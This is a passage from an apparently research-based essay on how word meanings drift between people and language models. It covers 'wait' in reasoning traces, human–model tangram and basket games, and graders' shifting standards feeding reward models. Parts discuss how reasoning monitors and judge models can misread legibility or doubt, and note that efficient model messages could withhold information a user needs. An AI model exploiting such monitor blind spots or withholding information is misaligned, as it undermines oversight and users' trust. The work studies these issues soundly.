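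These examples could be semantic drift or careless reasoning that the reward did not penalize. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether the model used the phrase in the same way across many problems, as Lee and colleagues did with "punk". The models' answers did at least depend on their written reasoning. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from a different problem, its original answer became less probable in every run.

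The reasoning of larger models can be much stranger. Sullivan and Koller quote a passage that the evaluation group METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which includes the line "Ear illusions." They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from such reasoning considerably reduced performance. This suggests the passages had some use for the models, but not that any particular word in them had acquired a stable new meaning. Other complaints from users are clearly about style. Sullivan and Koller's example from Anthropic's Claude models is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", an irritating sentence that a programmer can still work out to mean that only owners can merge.

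### What "wait" signals

The word "wait" lets researchers separate style from meaning more cleanly. Reasoning models often write it before they recheck a step, and some monitoring methods treat it as a sign of doubt. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through 120 models and training checkpoints, using competition mathematics problems.

They found that reward training rarely introduces the word "wait". In 18 training runs on models that hardly used it, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. It usually came from training text. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints, "wait" appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, which included written-out reasoning.

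The effect of later reward training on the word depended on the method. OLMo-3's own version more than doubled the word's frequency, while a different method applied to the same starting model slightly reduced it. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues first taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reward training, the model did not write the word once in about three million tokens, although its accuracy in mathematics had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

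These are changes in how often a model uses a word. To test what "wait" signals, Kou and colleagues gave models the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, then recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. In OLMo-3, style and meaning changed by different amounts.

| "Wait" in OLMo-3 | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per thousand tokens | 4.9 | 12.4 |
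| Share written as "Wait" with a comma | 88.9% | 37.5% |
| Average length of sentences that open with it | 11.8 words | 6.1 words |
| Chance of appearing after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| Chance of appearing after correct work | 19.9% | 25.4% |

The first three rows show how the frequency and form of "wait" changed. The model went from "Wait, is that correct?" to fragments such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1", and one solution contained the word 36 times. The last two rows show that the word kept its connection with errors. It became more likely after correct work, but more likely still after an error. Kou and colleagues had predicted that this connection would be lost, as words in human languages often lose content when they become very common.

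If one step in ten is wrong, Bayes' rule gives a 21% chance that a step followed by "wait" contained an error before reward training, and a 24% chance after. For steps not followed by "wait", the chance fell from about 7% to 4%. The word was therefore about as strong a sign of error as before, while its absence became a somewhat stronger sign that the step was correct. A monitor that only counted "wait" would have reported a large increase in doubt.

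The pattern does not hold for every kind of training. When OLMo-3 learned from worked examples and then from preference tuning, which trains a model to favour one of two answers, before reward training, the word's frequency rose only from 3.9 to 4.5 per thousand tokens, the comma became more common again, and the link with errors changed much less. Each series of checkpoints also comes from a single training run, and the test covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers inserted. Even so, the test captures meaning in a way that the legibility scores do not, because it holds the situation fixed and measures how often the word follows.

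As a shortcut, Kou and colleagues also had a language model judge whether sentences really revised an earlier step. They compared its labels with those of a panel of human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from before reward training and some from after. By the experts' labels, the share of real revisions rose from 1.3% before training to 15.9% after. The judge model agreed with the experts fairly well on individual sentences, but it labeled far too many sentences from before training as revisions, so by its labels the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second judge model's labels showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, so the choice of judge alone could determine whether OLMo-3 seemed to revise its work more or less often after training.

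## Laboratory games between people and language models

A person who talks to a language model can adapt to it, and the model can adapt to the person within the conversation. In the button game, the partner who adapted more slowly had more influence over what the words came to mean. Several research groups have put people and language models into the same reference games, which lets them study who adapts to whom.

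### How two people settle on a name

Many of these games use tangrams, which are figures built from simple geometric pieces. The figures vaguely resemble people or animals and have no agreed names. One player describes a figure and the other picks it out of a set. An early description might be "a dog smiling and looking left with its tail pointed up". A few rounds later, the same pair might shorten this to "happy dog", which works because both players remember the longer description.

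In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) studied this process in 151 pairs of people. Some figures were the target in all five blocks of the game, and others only once. Pairs became more accurate, briefer and faster with the repeated figures and improved much less with the others, so general practice or tiredness can't explain the change. The players swapped roles after each block and still converged on the same descriptions.

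Their agreement also spread to figures they had never discussed. Each player described 20 other figures before and after the game, and partners' descriptions of similar-looking figures became slightly more alike. The effect was small, and there was mixed evidence that repeating a name strengthened it. Still, it suggests that if the administrator and her chatbot settle on a length for "brief" committee summaries, that sense of the word might carry over to emails. But the players in Ji and colleagues' experiment wrote their later descriptions for the same partner, so it doesn't show whether they would have described the figures differently to someone else.

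### An invented language

*Shaping Shared Languages* compared 15 pairs of people, 15 simulated pairs of Llama 3 models and 15 pairs of one person and one model. As in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' chains of models, the players learned nonsense words for 15 of 27 combinations of shape, colour and number, played a reference game and then labelled all 27. In this study, the game had four rounds and four items to choose from.

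Pairs of people improved from 52% success in the first round to 80% in the last. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round and did not improve afterwards. Mixed pairs reached 66%, the lowest final score of the three but well above the 25% expected from guessing.

Pairs of language models reused labels more than pairs of people did. They used about 17 different words for the 27 meanings (62% unique), while pairs of people used about 23 (84%). The models' words were also longer. Mixed pairs, of one person and one model, made languages closer to the human ones in the number of different words, word length and the variety of word parts. This counts against a general shift towards the AI's language, which would have given the mixed pairs fewer and longer words.

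The experiment's design may have favored the human participants. The model's vocabulary was stored in its prompt, and the software replaced the word for an item whenever the game produced a new one, so the old word no longer influenced the model. The people soon dropped most of the words they had learned, and some invented devices such as repeating a label to show number ("pufepufe" for two green shapes). However, the comparison covers general features of the languages and does not trace which partner introduced each word.

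### Tangrams in English

Pairs made up of a person and OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse relative to other pairs when they had to describe tangrams in English. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing ten figures over 50 rounds, split into five blocks that each showed every figure once. After each description, the other player chose a figure and both saw whether the choice was right, but they could not discuss it.

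| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | One person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy in the last block | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | Between the other two |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | About 30 |
| Word overlap with the figure's previous description, last block | 0.43 | About twice the human figure | 0.30 |

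(Overlap is the share of all the different words in two successive descriptions that appear in both.)

Analogies such as "the ice skater" made up 68% of descriptions between people but only 5% between copies of GPT-5, which tended to describe the geometric shapes. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name that the model did not adopt. The model was also no more likely to reuse its wording when the person had understood it than when they had not. When paired with another copy of itself, it was more likely to reuse wording that had been understood.

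Jones and colleagues then tested whether style alone explained the trouble. They gave GPT-5 a "Humanlike" prompt, which told it to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Its partners judged it to be human 59% of the time, against 12% with the original prompt. Descriptions in mixed pairs became as short as those between people, and accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy remained well below that of human pairs and word overlap was also lower. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well while keeping their descriptions short.

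Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can form a convention. "Leaping dancer" is a good name only for a partner who can see a dancer in the figure. If the model matches the name to a different figure, shortening it won't help. The new prompt also led the model to reuse descriptions that had worked, so failing to reuse them cannot fully explain the remaining gap.

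If two copies of GPT-5 saw the figures alike, they should have understood each other better than the mixed pairs did from the start, but they began at 56%, almost the same as the mixed pairs. Memory may explain some of their later success. A model can look back at a 56-word description and the figure that went with it, then succeed by repeating the description almost exactly, while a person would struggle to remember it. Memory is a weaker explanation for the second experiment, where a name like "leaping dancer" is easy for a person to remember.

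People and the model also misunderstood each other before any conventions had formed. Mixed pairs trailed human pairs by 27 percentage points in the first block and by about 23 in the last. Researchers who tested only at the end could have mistaken this gap for pragmatic drift, although the interaction had slightly reduced it.

### Agreement without a shared history

Two copies of a model may use the same words because they learned them from each other or because they would have chosen those words anyway. To separate these possibilities, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares real partners with "pseudo-dyads". Each pseudo-dyad matches one player's description of a figure with a description of the same figure by a player from another pair, at a similar point in the game.

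People's words overlapped more with their partner's than with a stranger's, and the difference grew during the game. GPT-5's words overlapped about as much with a stranger's as with its partner's, so its agreement seems to come from its training and the task, not from a history with a particular partner. Wang and colleagues call the human agreements "conceptual pacts", which belong to one pair, and reserve "convention" for the usage of a whole community.

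This appears to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 pairs improved from 56% to 99%, which suggests that they learned by playing. Wang and colleagues' game may have left less to learn, because a model that can identify a piece from a first description has little need to work out a private name for it. They chose a GPT-5 setting that already succeeded 94% of the time in trials, and their pieces differed in colour and size as well as outline.

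### Who gives the directions

The result can also depend on who describes and who listens. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a director to guide a matcher in arranging 12 pictures of baskets. The partners kept the same roles for four rounds and could chat freely. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the two roles.

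Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% and used fewer words each round. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by roughly 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked clarifying questions at first, then gave up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and did not improve, and the partners exchanged far more messages.

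A small follow-up in the same paper supports the idea that differing interpretations matter. Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with models from Google and Anthropic, running each combination at most twice. In the last round, these mixed pairs placed 8% to 63% of the baskets correctly, compared with 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2. Part of the apparent gap between people and AI may therefore exist between any two partners that learned differently.

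People guided GPT-5 much better than language models did in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*. In each of 15 rounds, an instructor looked at a picture of an animal and told GPT-5, in ordinary language, how to write code that would draw it. Either the new drawing or the previous one was then kept. Separate human judges rated how closely each drawing matched the picture.

Drawings from human and AI instructors started out about equally good. With people instructing and choosing, the ratings rose by 23% over the 15 rounds, but with GPT-5 in both roles they fell. Human instructions averaged 18 words, and GPT-5's averaged 755. People asked for changes, using words such as "make", "body" and "head" for every animal, while GPT-5 described the target with words such as "soft", "slightly" and "fur". Limiting GPT-5's instructions to 10, 20 or 30 words did not stop the decline,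 just as matching the length of human messages was not enough in the tangram game.

Here GPT-5 worked better from a person's instructions than from its own, the reverse of the tangram result. Two copies of GPT-5 win a tangram round if they choose the same figure, even if no person could follow their description. In the drawing task, a drawing succeeds only if people find it similar to the picture, so two copies get no credit for merely understanding each other. When a person gave the instructions and GPT-5 only chose which drawing to keep, the results were about as good as with people in both roles, so the disadvantage came mainly from AI instructions.

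### Which partner moves

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) directly measured who adopted whose words, which none of these scores does, in about 35,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT in eight languages. Blevins calculated how much more often a speaker used a word or type of word when the other party's previous message contained it. For common nouns in English, the increase averaged 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. In two collections of conversations between people, it was 10 to 13 points.

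Users picked up ChatGPT's nouns about as much as people pick up each other's, while ChatGPT picked up users' nouns about three times as much. The difference appeared in all eight languages. But a chatbot usually answers questions on a topic the user has chosen, so an answer about kites will contain the word "kite". Blevins also checked only whether words appeared, not what they meant. If the administrator asks for a "brief" summary and the chatbot replies "Here is a brief summary", that counts as adaptation even if the summary runs to three pages.

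People may also leave more of the adjusting to a model. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had 20 people play a game in which two players each write a word, see the other's word, and then try to write the same word without repeating any earlier one. One game with OpenAI's GPT-4o began with "sunshine" and "cellar" and ended on the seventh turn, when both players wrote "door". Games averaged 8.4 rounds with the model and 6.4 with another person.

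When playing with the model, people chose words less closely related to their partner's last word. They did this whether the screen described the partner as a human or an AI, so they were reacting to the model's behaviour rather than its label. Cazalets and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model's words moving closer to theirs and waited for the words to match. This is plausible, but people did not stay measurably closer to their own previous words, and when asked, they did not report a different strategy from the model. GPT-4o's words may instead have been harder to build on.

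Older experiments found that people reused a partner's words more when they believed the partner was a computer. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) links this to a belief that computers had limited language skills, and predicts that the effect will weaken now that people know computers are more capable. In collaborative story writing, *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) found that people's contributions were slightly closer in meaning to their own previous turn than to the language model's.

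The main evidence in the other direction comes from *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). People solved a puzzle with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had to identify the same pieces they did. They were more likely to adopt the model's names for things than the model was to adopt theirs. Someone trying to finish a puzzle has good reason to use whatever name seems to work with the model. The administrator might do the same if "three sentences" reliably gets her a short summary and "brief" does not. She would then be changing her wording, but she could still mean the same thing by "brief".

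### Training a model to form conventions

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions as people do. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took examples from television scripts in which a character first mentions something at length and later refers to it briefly. They trained two small models to prefer the shorter form for later mentions. In a game of describing everyday objects without naming them, one model's messages shrank by 26% and the other's by 14%, while those from versions without this training often got longer.

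The listener in those tests was another model. People playing the speaker still got down to shorter messages, about 17 characters each against 31 for the better of the two models. But the human average covers only people who formed conventions. It leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, many apparently because they thought the rules required it.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model to describe pictures and tested it with human listeners. During training, the speaker produced four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model tried to identify the picture from each one. Training then favoured the shortest successful description over longer or failed ones. With human listeners, the speaker's messages about photographs became 41% shorter over the game, while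 success rose by 16%. For tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success.

Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, mattered. Training for success alone produced messages that grew 7% longer during the game. Training for brevity alone reduced accuracy with a simulated listener almost to chance. The longer messages fit the earlier suggestion that reward pressure could push "brief" towards longer text.

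In these games, the model coined the names and the person learned them. These conventions helped the person but also gave the model more influence over the pair's language. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that efficient communication could leave out something the listener needs. For example, a model that recommends a product in very few words may be withholding important information.

### Why the results disagree

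The mixed pairs' results varied with the design of the game.

| Game | Language | What the model could look back on | Who described | Result for mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shaping Shared Languages* | Invented | Its current vocabulary | Both in turn | 66% success, with a language closer to people's |
| Jones and colleagues | English | Earlier descriptions and pictures | Both in turn | 54% rising to about 70% |
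| Zeng and colleagues, person directing | English | Earlier messages, but not earlier pictures | Person | Low accuracy, no improvement |
| Zeng and colleagues, AI directing | English | Earlier messages, but not earlier pictures | AI | About 85%, then a steep fall |

With invented words, neither partner starts with an established usage. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, the software also gave the model the shape, colour and number of each item as text. A person and the model could disagree about what to call two green shapes, but not about whether they were green. With tangrams and baskets, partners can also disagree about what the items look like. The invented-language result therefore shows that a model can adapt to human naming habits when both partners already distinguish the items by the same features.

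Two copies of GPT-5.2 got worse at matching baskets while two copies of GPT-5 got better at matching tangrams, possibly because the basket game did not keep pictures from earlier rounds in the prompt. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) repeated the basket game with pairs of models and kept those pictures. Accuracy was high in every condition, including those with GPT-5.2. They also corrected some of the code and changed other details, so the pictures may not account for all of the improvement.

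In the same experiment, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how many words the models used. With a prompt that included an instruction to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5 used 710, with little shortening over five rounds. A second prompt, which called for descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE", reduced these averages by 63% and 76% respectively. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the researchers could not attribute the whole reduction to the request for brevity. But "concise" clearly did not have the effect a person might expect, even in the first round, before any drift could have occurred.

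The choice of model also mattered. With the demand for short descriptions, GPT-5.5 kept its accuracy at 97.5% in the last round, while GPT-5.2 fell to 92.5%. An untrained GPT-5.2 directing people through 12 baskets failed badly, whereas Vaduguru and colleagues' much smaller model, trained for the purpose and choosing among four pictures, directed them well. The outcome therefore depends on how hard the task is and what the model has learned to do, as well as on whether a person or an AI is directing.

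### From names to standards

Each of these games lasted a single sitting, usually about an hour, and the models' weights stayed fixed. A person who uses a chatbot for a year may form stronger habits, and retraining may change the chatbot. Blevins's conversations were real, but they were also short, with at most ten exchanges each.

The partners also shared a goal. GPT-5 gained nothing from making a person choose the wrong tangram, so these experiments could not reveal a system that benefits from a misunderstanding. Mistakes were also easy to notice. In Jones and colleagues' game, both partners saw the correct figure after every round. The administrator has no correct answer to check a summary against, because she judges whether it is brief by her own standard, which may have changed. The words in these games name objects, while "brief", "safe" and "helpful" express standards, which a person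 can change without appearing to make a mistake.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with strangers could help explain such a change. Suppose the administrator's standard for "brief" had changed after months with a chatbot. If her new standard matched her own chatbot's summaries better than those written for other users, the change probably came from their shared history. If it matched both equally well, she might have picked it up from chatbots in general, or from colleagues who use them.

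## How people's standards shift while they grade AI output

The words on a grading form, such as "helpful" or "harmful", are feedback terms. The grades people give for them often become training data, but people's standards for these terms can change as they grade.

### Finding criteria by grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and selects the checks that agree best with those grades. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

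The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output that listed anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Others had to work out whether a rule against hashtags meant that the model should leave out "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike".

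People need criteria before they can grade, which is a problem because they discover those criteria by grading. Grading first did not solve this, because participants who did so still refined their criteria afterwards. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a person's standards can change even when their grades look consistent.

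The two kinds of drift affect the AI's score in opposite ways. If an output must meet every criterion to pass, adding a criterion can only lower the pass rate, while relaxing "all" to "most" can only raise it. Shankar and colleagues did not measure which effect was larger. They argue that more time would not have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. This is plausible, but it can't be tested in a single short session.

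### Learning or overfitting

A grader who changes her criteria may have learned something about the task, or may only have grown used to one set of outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compare the second possibility to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for three tasks. Participants wrote one set from the task description alone, then revised or added to it after reading three AI answers.

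Some of the additions corrected real faults. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added a rule against both. Other additions described what the answers already looked like. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting before they saw any answers, but wrote an average of 1.4 each afterwards. Experts, lay users and the language models that did the same exercise all shifted their criteria towards features of the answers they saw.

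Szymanski and colleagues leave open how much of this was overfitting. Their design can't answer the question because everyone read the same three answers and also had a second chance to think about the task. A group that wrote criteria twice without reading any answers would show the effect of the extra time. Giving different answers to different groups would show how much the criteria depended on which answers people read.

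Both effects appear in *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), in which a model wrote grading criteria for spreadsheet tasks and then revised them after comparing attempts by three models. On 27 tasks where this led to revisions, the criteria covered 48.6% of the corrections that the benchmark's checker required, up from 38.5%. But they also passed 61% of 19 workbooks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the checker marked wrong, up from 11%. In some of these cases the checker's answer was mistaken, but in others the revised criteria allowed an error that all three models had made. Similarly, a person who grades only one chatbot's work can start to see a fault that appears in every answer as part of the task.

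### When the thing being judged becomes rare

Standards can also move when the criteria stay the same and only the mix of examples changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. That share stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers had barely changed.

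The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that a concept expands as examples of it become rare. They found the same pattern in judgments about faces and ethics, and found that the concept of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common.

| Question | People in the study | Share of clear examples, start to end | Change in judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 50% to 6% | More borderline dots called blue |
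| Is this dot blue? | 22 | 6% to 50% | Fewer borderline dots called blue |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 50% to 6% | More borderline faces called threatening |
| Should this study go ahead? | 84 | 33% to 4% | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

(About half of each study's participants saw no change in the mix.)

The faces were computer-generated blends of those that other people had rated most and least threatening. In the ethics task, participants acted as a review board. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give volunteers a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching.

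Levari and colleagues report the size of the shift with curves and model coefficients, not as a single percentage. The curves for dots separate in the middle of the colour range, so people's judgments changed mainly for borderline cases. Telling participants in advance that blue dots would become less common did not prevent the shift, and neither did making the change abrupt.

In another study, Levari and colleagues told some participants to judge each colour the same way throughout, and offered some of them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The coefficient comparing each group with the stable group was 22.0 with no such instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone, and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. The instruction and bonus together reduced the shift by roughly a third, but the instruction alone did not reduce it. A larger or more certain bonus might have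 reduced the shift further.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated the colour result. It also reports that the mix of colours changed how similar people judged the colours to be, even when nobody had to call them blue or purple. This suggests the effect is partly a change in perception and not only in how people use the word.

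The scope of the effect is less certain. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), point to studies that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which would be odd if a change in prevalence were enough to produce it. They also discuss the leading explanation, range–frequency theory, in which people judge an item partly by where it falls between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items. When blue dots become rare, a purplish-blue dot ranks among the bluest. In support of the theory, Levari later found that the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples.

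Feedback can reverse the effect. When people learn after each judgment whether they were right, they become less likely to put a borderline item in the rare category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found this with dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* attributes it partly to people learning from feedback how rare the targets are. Someone who knows that very few dots are blue has reason to doubt that an ambiguous dot is blue.

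### Which way graders of AI would move

None of these experiments used AI output, so applying them to chatbots takes some inference. Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers a model gives in January are clearly harmful and 20 are borderline. Graders label all of the clear cases and a quarter of the borderline ones "harmful", 35 in total. By December, training has cut the clear cases to 5, and 20 answers are still borderline. If graders now label three-quarters of the borderline answers harmful, they report 20 harmful answers in 100, compared with the 10 they would have reported by their January standard.

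Here the shift makes the standard stricter and hides part of the model's improvement. The meaning of "harmful" has drifted, but against the AI.

If bad answers become more common, graders are likely to become more lenient, just as people called fewer dots blue when blue dots became more common. The score of a model that gets worse would then fall by less than it should. The meaning of a word of praise can also shift. If fifty-word summaries become rare, the administrator may start to count hundred-word ones as brief, because they are now among the shortest she sees.

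This fits her story but can't explain all of it. A judge who went purely by rank would approve the same share of summaries however long they became. Judging by rank alone could therefore keep the chatbot's success rate at session 1's 77% but not raise it to 85%, though a few very long summaries might raise it by making all the others look short. Otherwise, something else must have changed her standard, such as habit or a real shift in what she needs.

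Feedback can also make raters more lenient. Suppose a grading company tells its raters after each answer whether they agreed with an expert. As harmful answers become rare, the raters may learn to expect none and accept borderline ones, making an improving model look even better than it is. Machine judges might do the same. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on correctly labelled examples and tested it on a set where one category was rare. It identified nearly all the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. That network was far simpler than a language model, so the result only justifies testing machine judges for the problem.

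The most direct evidence that graders are lenient towards AI output comes from *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025). The study asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that, unknown to the participants, was the same both times. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to improve how their system selected ideas.

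The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the unchanged human idea scored 0.44 points higher. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, Zhang and colleagues found no gain for the AI (−0.16 points, 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45). If the correction is right, a developer who compared only the AI ratings would have mistaken a change in how the judges scored for an improvement in the system.

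But the evidence for a general rise in leniency is weak. The interval for the repeated idea runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be chance. The correction also assumes that each person became equally lenient towards the human idea and the AI ones. That might be wrong if, for instance, weeks of reading weaker AI ideas made the human idea look better. The study had no group that rated only human ideas, so it can't show that exposure to AI caused any shift. Still, the apparent gain was too small to distinguish from a change in the raters.

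### What pooled labels teach

Shifting standards enter training through stored labels. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts how a person would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. If labels from different months share one name, such as "brief", the reward model learns a mixture of the standards people held in those months. This happens even if the system has no incentive to influence its graders.

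The invented figures for the administrator's summaries show how the mixture works. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 labels from people who share the administrator's session 1 standard and 2,000 from people who share her session 50 standard. Each group labels summaries of the lengths the chatbot was writing in the matching session.

| Length of summary | Early labels: "brief" / total | Late labels: "brief" / total | Share "brief" when pooled |
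|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 words | 1,330 / 1,400 (95%) | 190 / 200 (95%) | 95% |
| 60 to 150 words | 200 / 500 (40%) | 1,140 / 1,200 (95%) | 79% |
| Over 150 words | 5 / 100 (5%) | 360 / 600 (60%) | 52% |

For the longest summaries, averaging the two standards equally would give 32.5%, but the pooled figure is 52%. The chatbot wrote few long summaries in the early period, so six of every seven labels for them reflect the later standard. Even when both periods contribute the same number of labels overall, pooling gives the later standard the most weight on the kinds of output that have become more common.

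A reward model trained on the pooled data would predict that a summary of over 150 words is slightly more likely than not to be labeled brief. People in the early period would almost never have called such a summary brief. Training the chatbot on those predictions would do much less to discourage long summaries, and people would then grade the chatbot's new summaries to produce the next batch of labels.

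Pooling can also make the reward model stricter toward the AI if graders have become stricter about "harmful", because the pool includes their newer labels. In either case, the pooled data alone will appear to show disagreement between raters, even though each group may have been consistent.

### Keeping track of the standard

The simplest check is to have people grade some of the same outputs again, mixed in with new ones. Since the outputs are identical, any change in those grades comes from the raters. Zhang and colleagues recommend including such repeats in every round of a system's development. They gave each rater only one repeat to keep the survey short, which made the measure noisy. Given the variation they found, a study of the same design would need about 200 raters for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.44-point shift. Giving each rater several repeats would reduce the noise, though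 raters may remember them.

After each revision of the criteria, Hasanbeig and colleagues can regrade the same stored workbooks, so a change in score can't be due to a new attempt at the task. Once the criteria pass their checks, the software freezes them and stores a hash, a short code that would no longer match the text if anyone altered it.

Dating each version of a criterion serves a similar purpose. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a developer quietly changing the instructions for a model that grades answers from 0 to 4. The original instructions describe the model as a strict evaluator, and the new version also tells it to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. A lower average after that change would not be evidence that the system being graded had got worse, but anyone without a record of the versions could easily conclude that it had. *LLJ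 Cards* (2026) recommends that people who use models as judges write down what each criterion is meant to capture, how they define it and where the definition falls short.

Rewriting a criterion does not guarantee that the grading will change, though. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 graded health conversations without changing the answers. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The model judge did so in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from Llama. Regrading a fixed set under both versions would reveal this failure, but the dates alone would not.

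Unlike a shifting standard, a fixed test set covers only the problems people knew about when they chose it. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a tool that lets the set grow. When a user marks an output as wrong, the tool asks for a short reason and generates similar cases for the user to label. The user then revises the model's instructions and compares its behaviour before and after the revision on every case collected so far. In a study, 16 people built larger test sets and wrote more detailed instructions with this tool than with a simpler one.

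The tool keeps every label, so a growing set can mix old and new standards. A case someone labelled in March may fail under the rule she adopted in June. Storing the date and the criterion version with each label would show which cases need to be reviewed. Penalties during training restrain the model but don't address changes in its graders' standards.

### Room to learn

One objection to freezing a standard is that it stops people from learning. The dietitian was right to add a rule against diets she considered harmful, and holding her to her first list would have made the grading worse. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that relies on this kind of learning. The tool derives its criteria from the outputs people have read instead of requiring a complete list in advance.

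The meaning of some words should also shift with circumstances. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper, who should start counting speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out. A radiologist, however, should not broaden the definition of a tumour when tumours become rare. The standard for "brief" may need to shift as it does for "ripe", since how much the administrator can read depends on her other work. The standard for "safe" should usually stay fixed, as it does for "tumour".

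A grader can adopt a new standard and still keep a record of the old one. When the administrator decides that a hundred words can be brief, she can write that down as a second version, grade the same summaries under both, and use whichever suits her work. The session 50 summaries would then have two scores, 85% under the new version and 35% under the old. The developer could see that the difference comes from the standard, and could train on one set of labels without mixing the two.

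It remains hard to tell whether people change their criteria because they have learned something or because they have grown used to the model's output. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs and then return to look for errors and omissions, though they have not yet tested this in practice. The early list would show which criteria came from an expert's own knowledge and make the reason for each later change easier to examine. The dietitian could defend her new rule from what she knows about diets, without mentioning the chatbot. The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may also have had a good reason, but if they did so only because the model often failed the stricter rule, they lowered the standard to fit the output.

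## What records of public language show

Comparing a grader's use of a word with other people's can show whether the grader's standard has moved, but only if other people's usage has stayed the same. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have looked for signs that public language is moving towards the way language models write, mostly by counting words that the models overuse, such as "delve".

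### AI-associated words in speech and news

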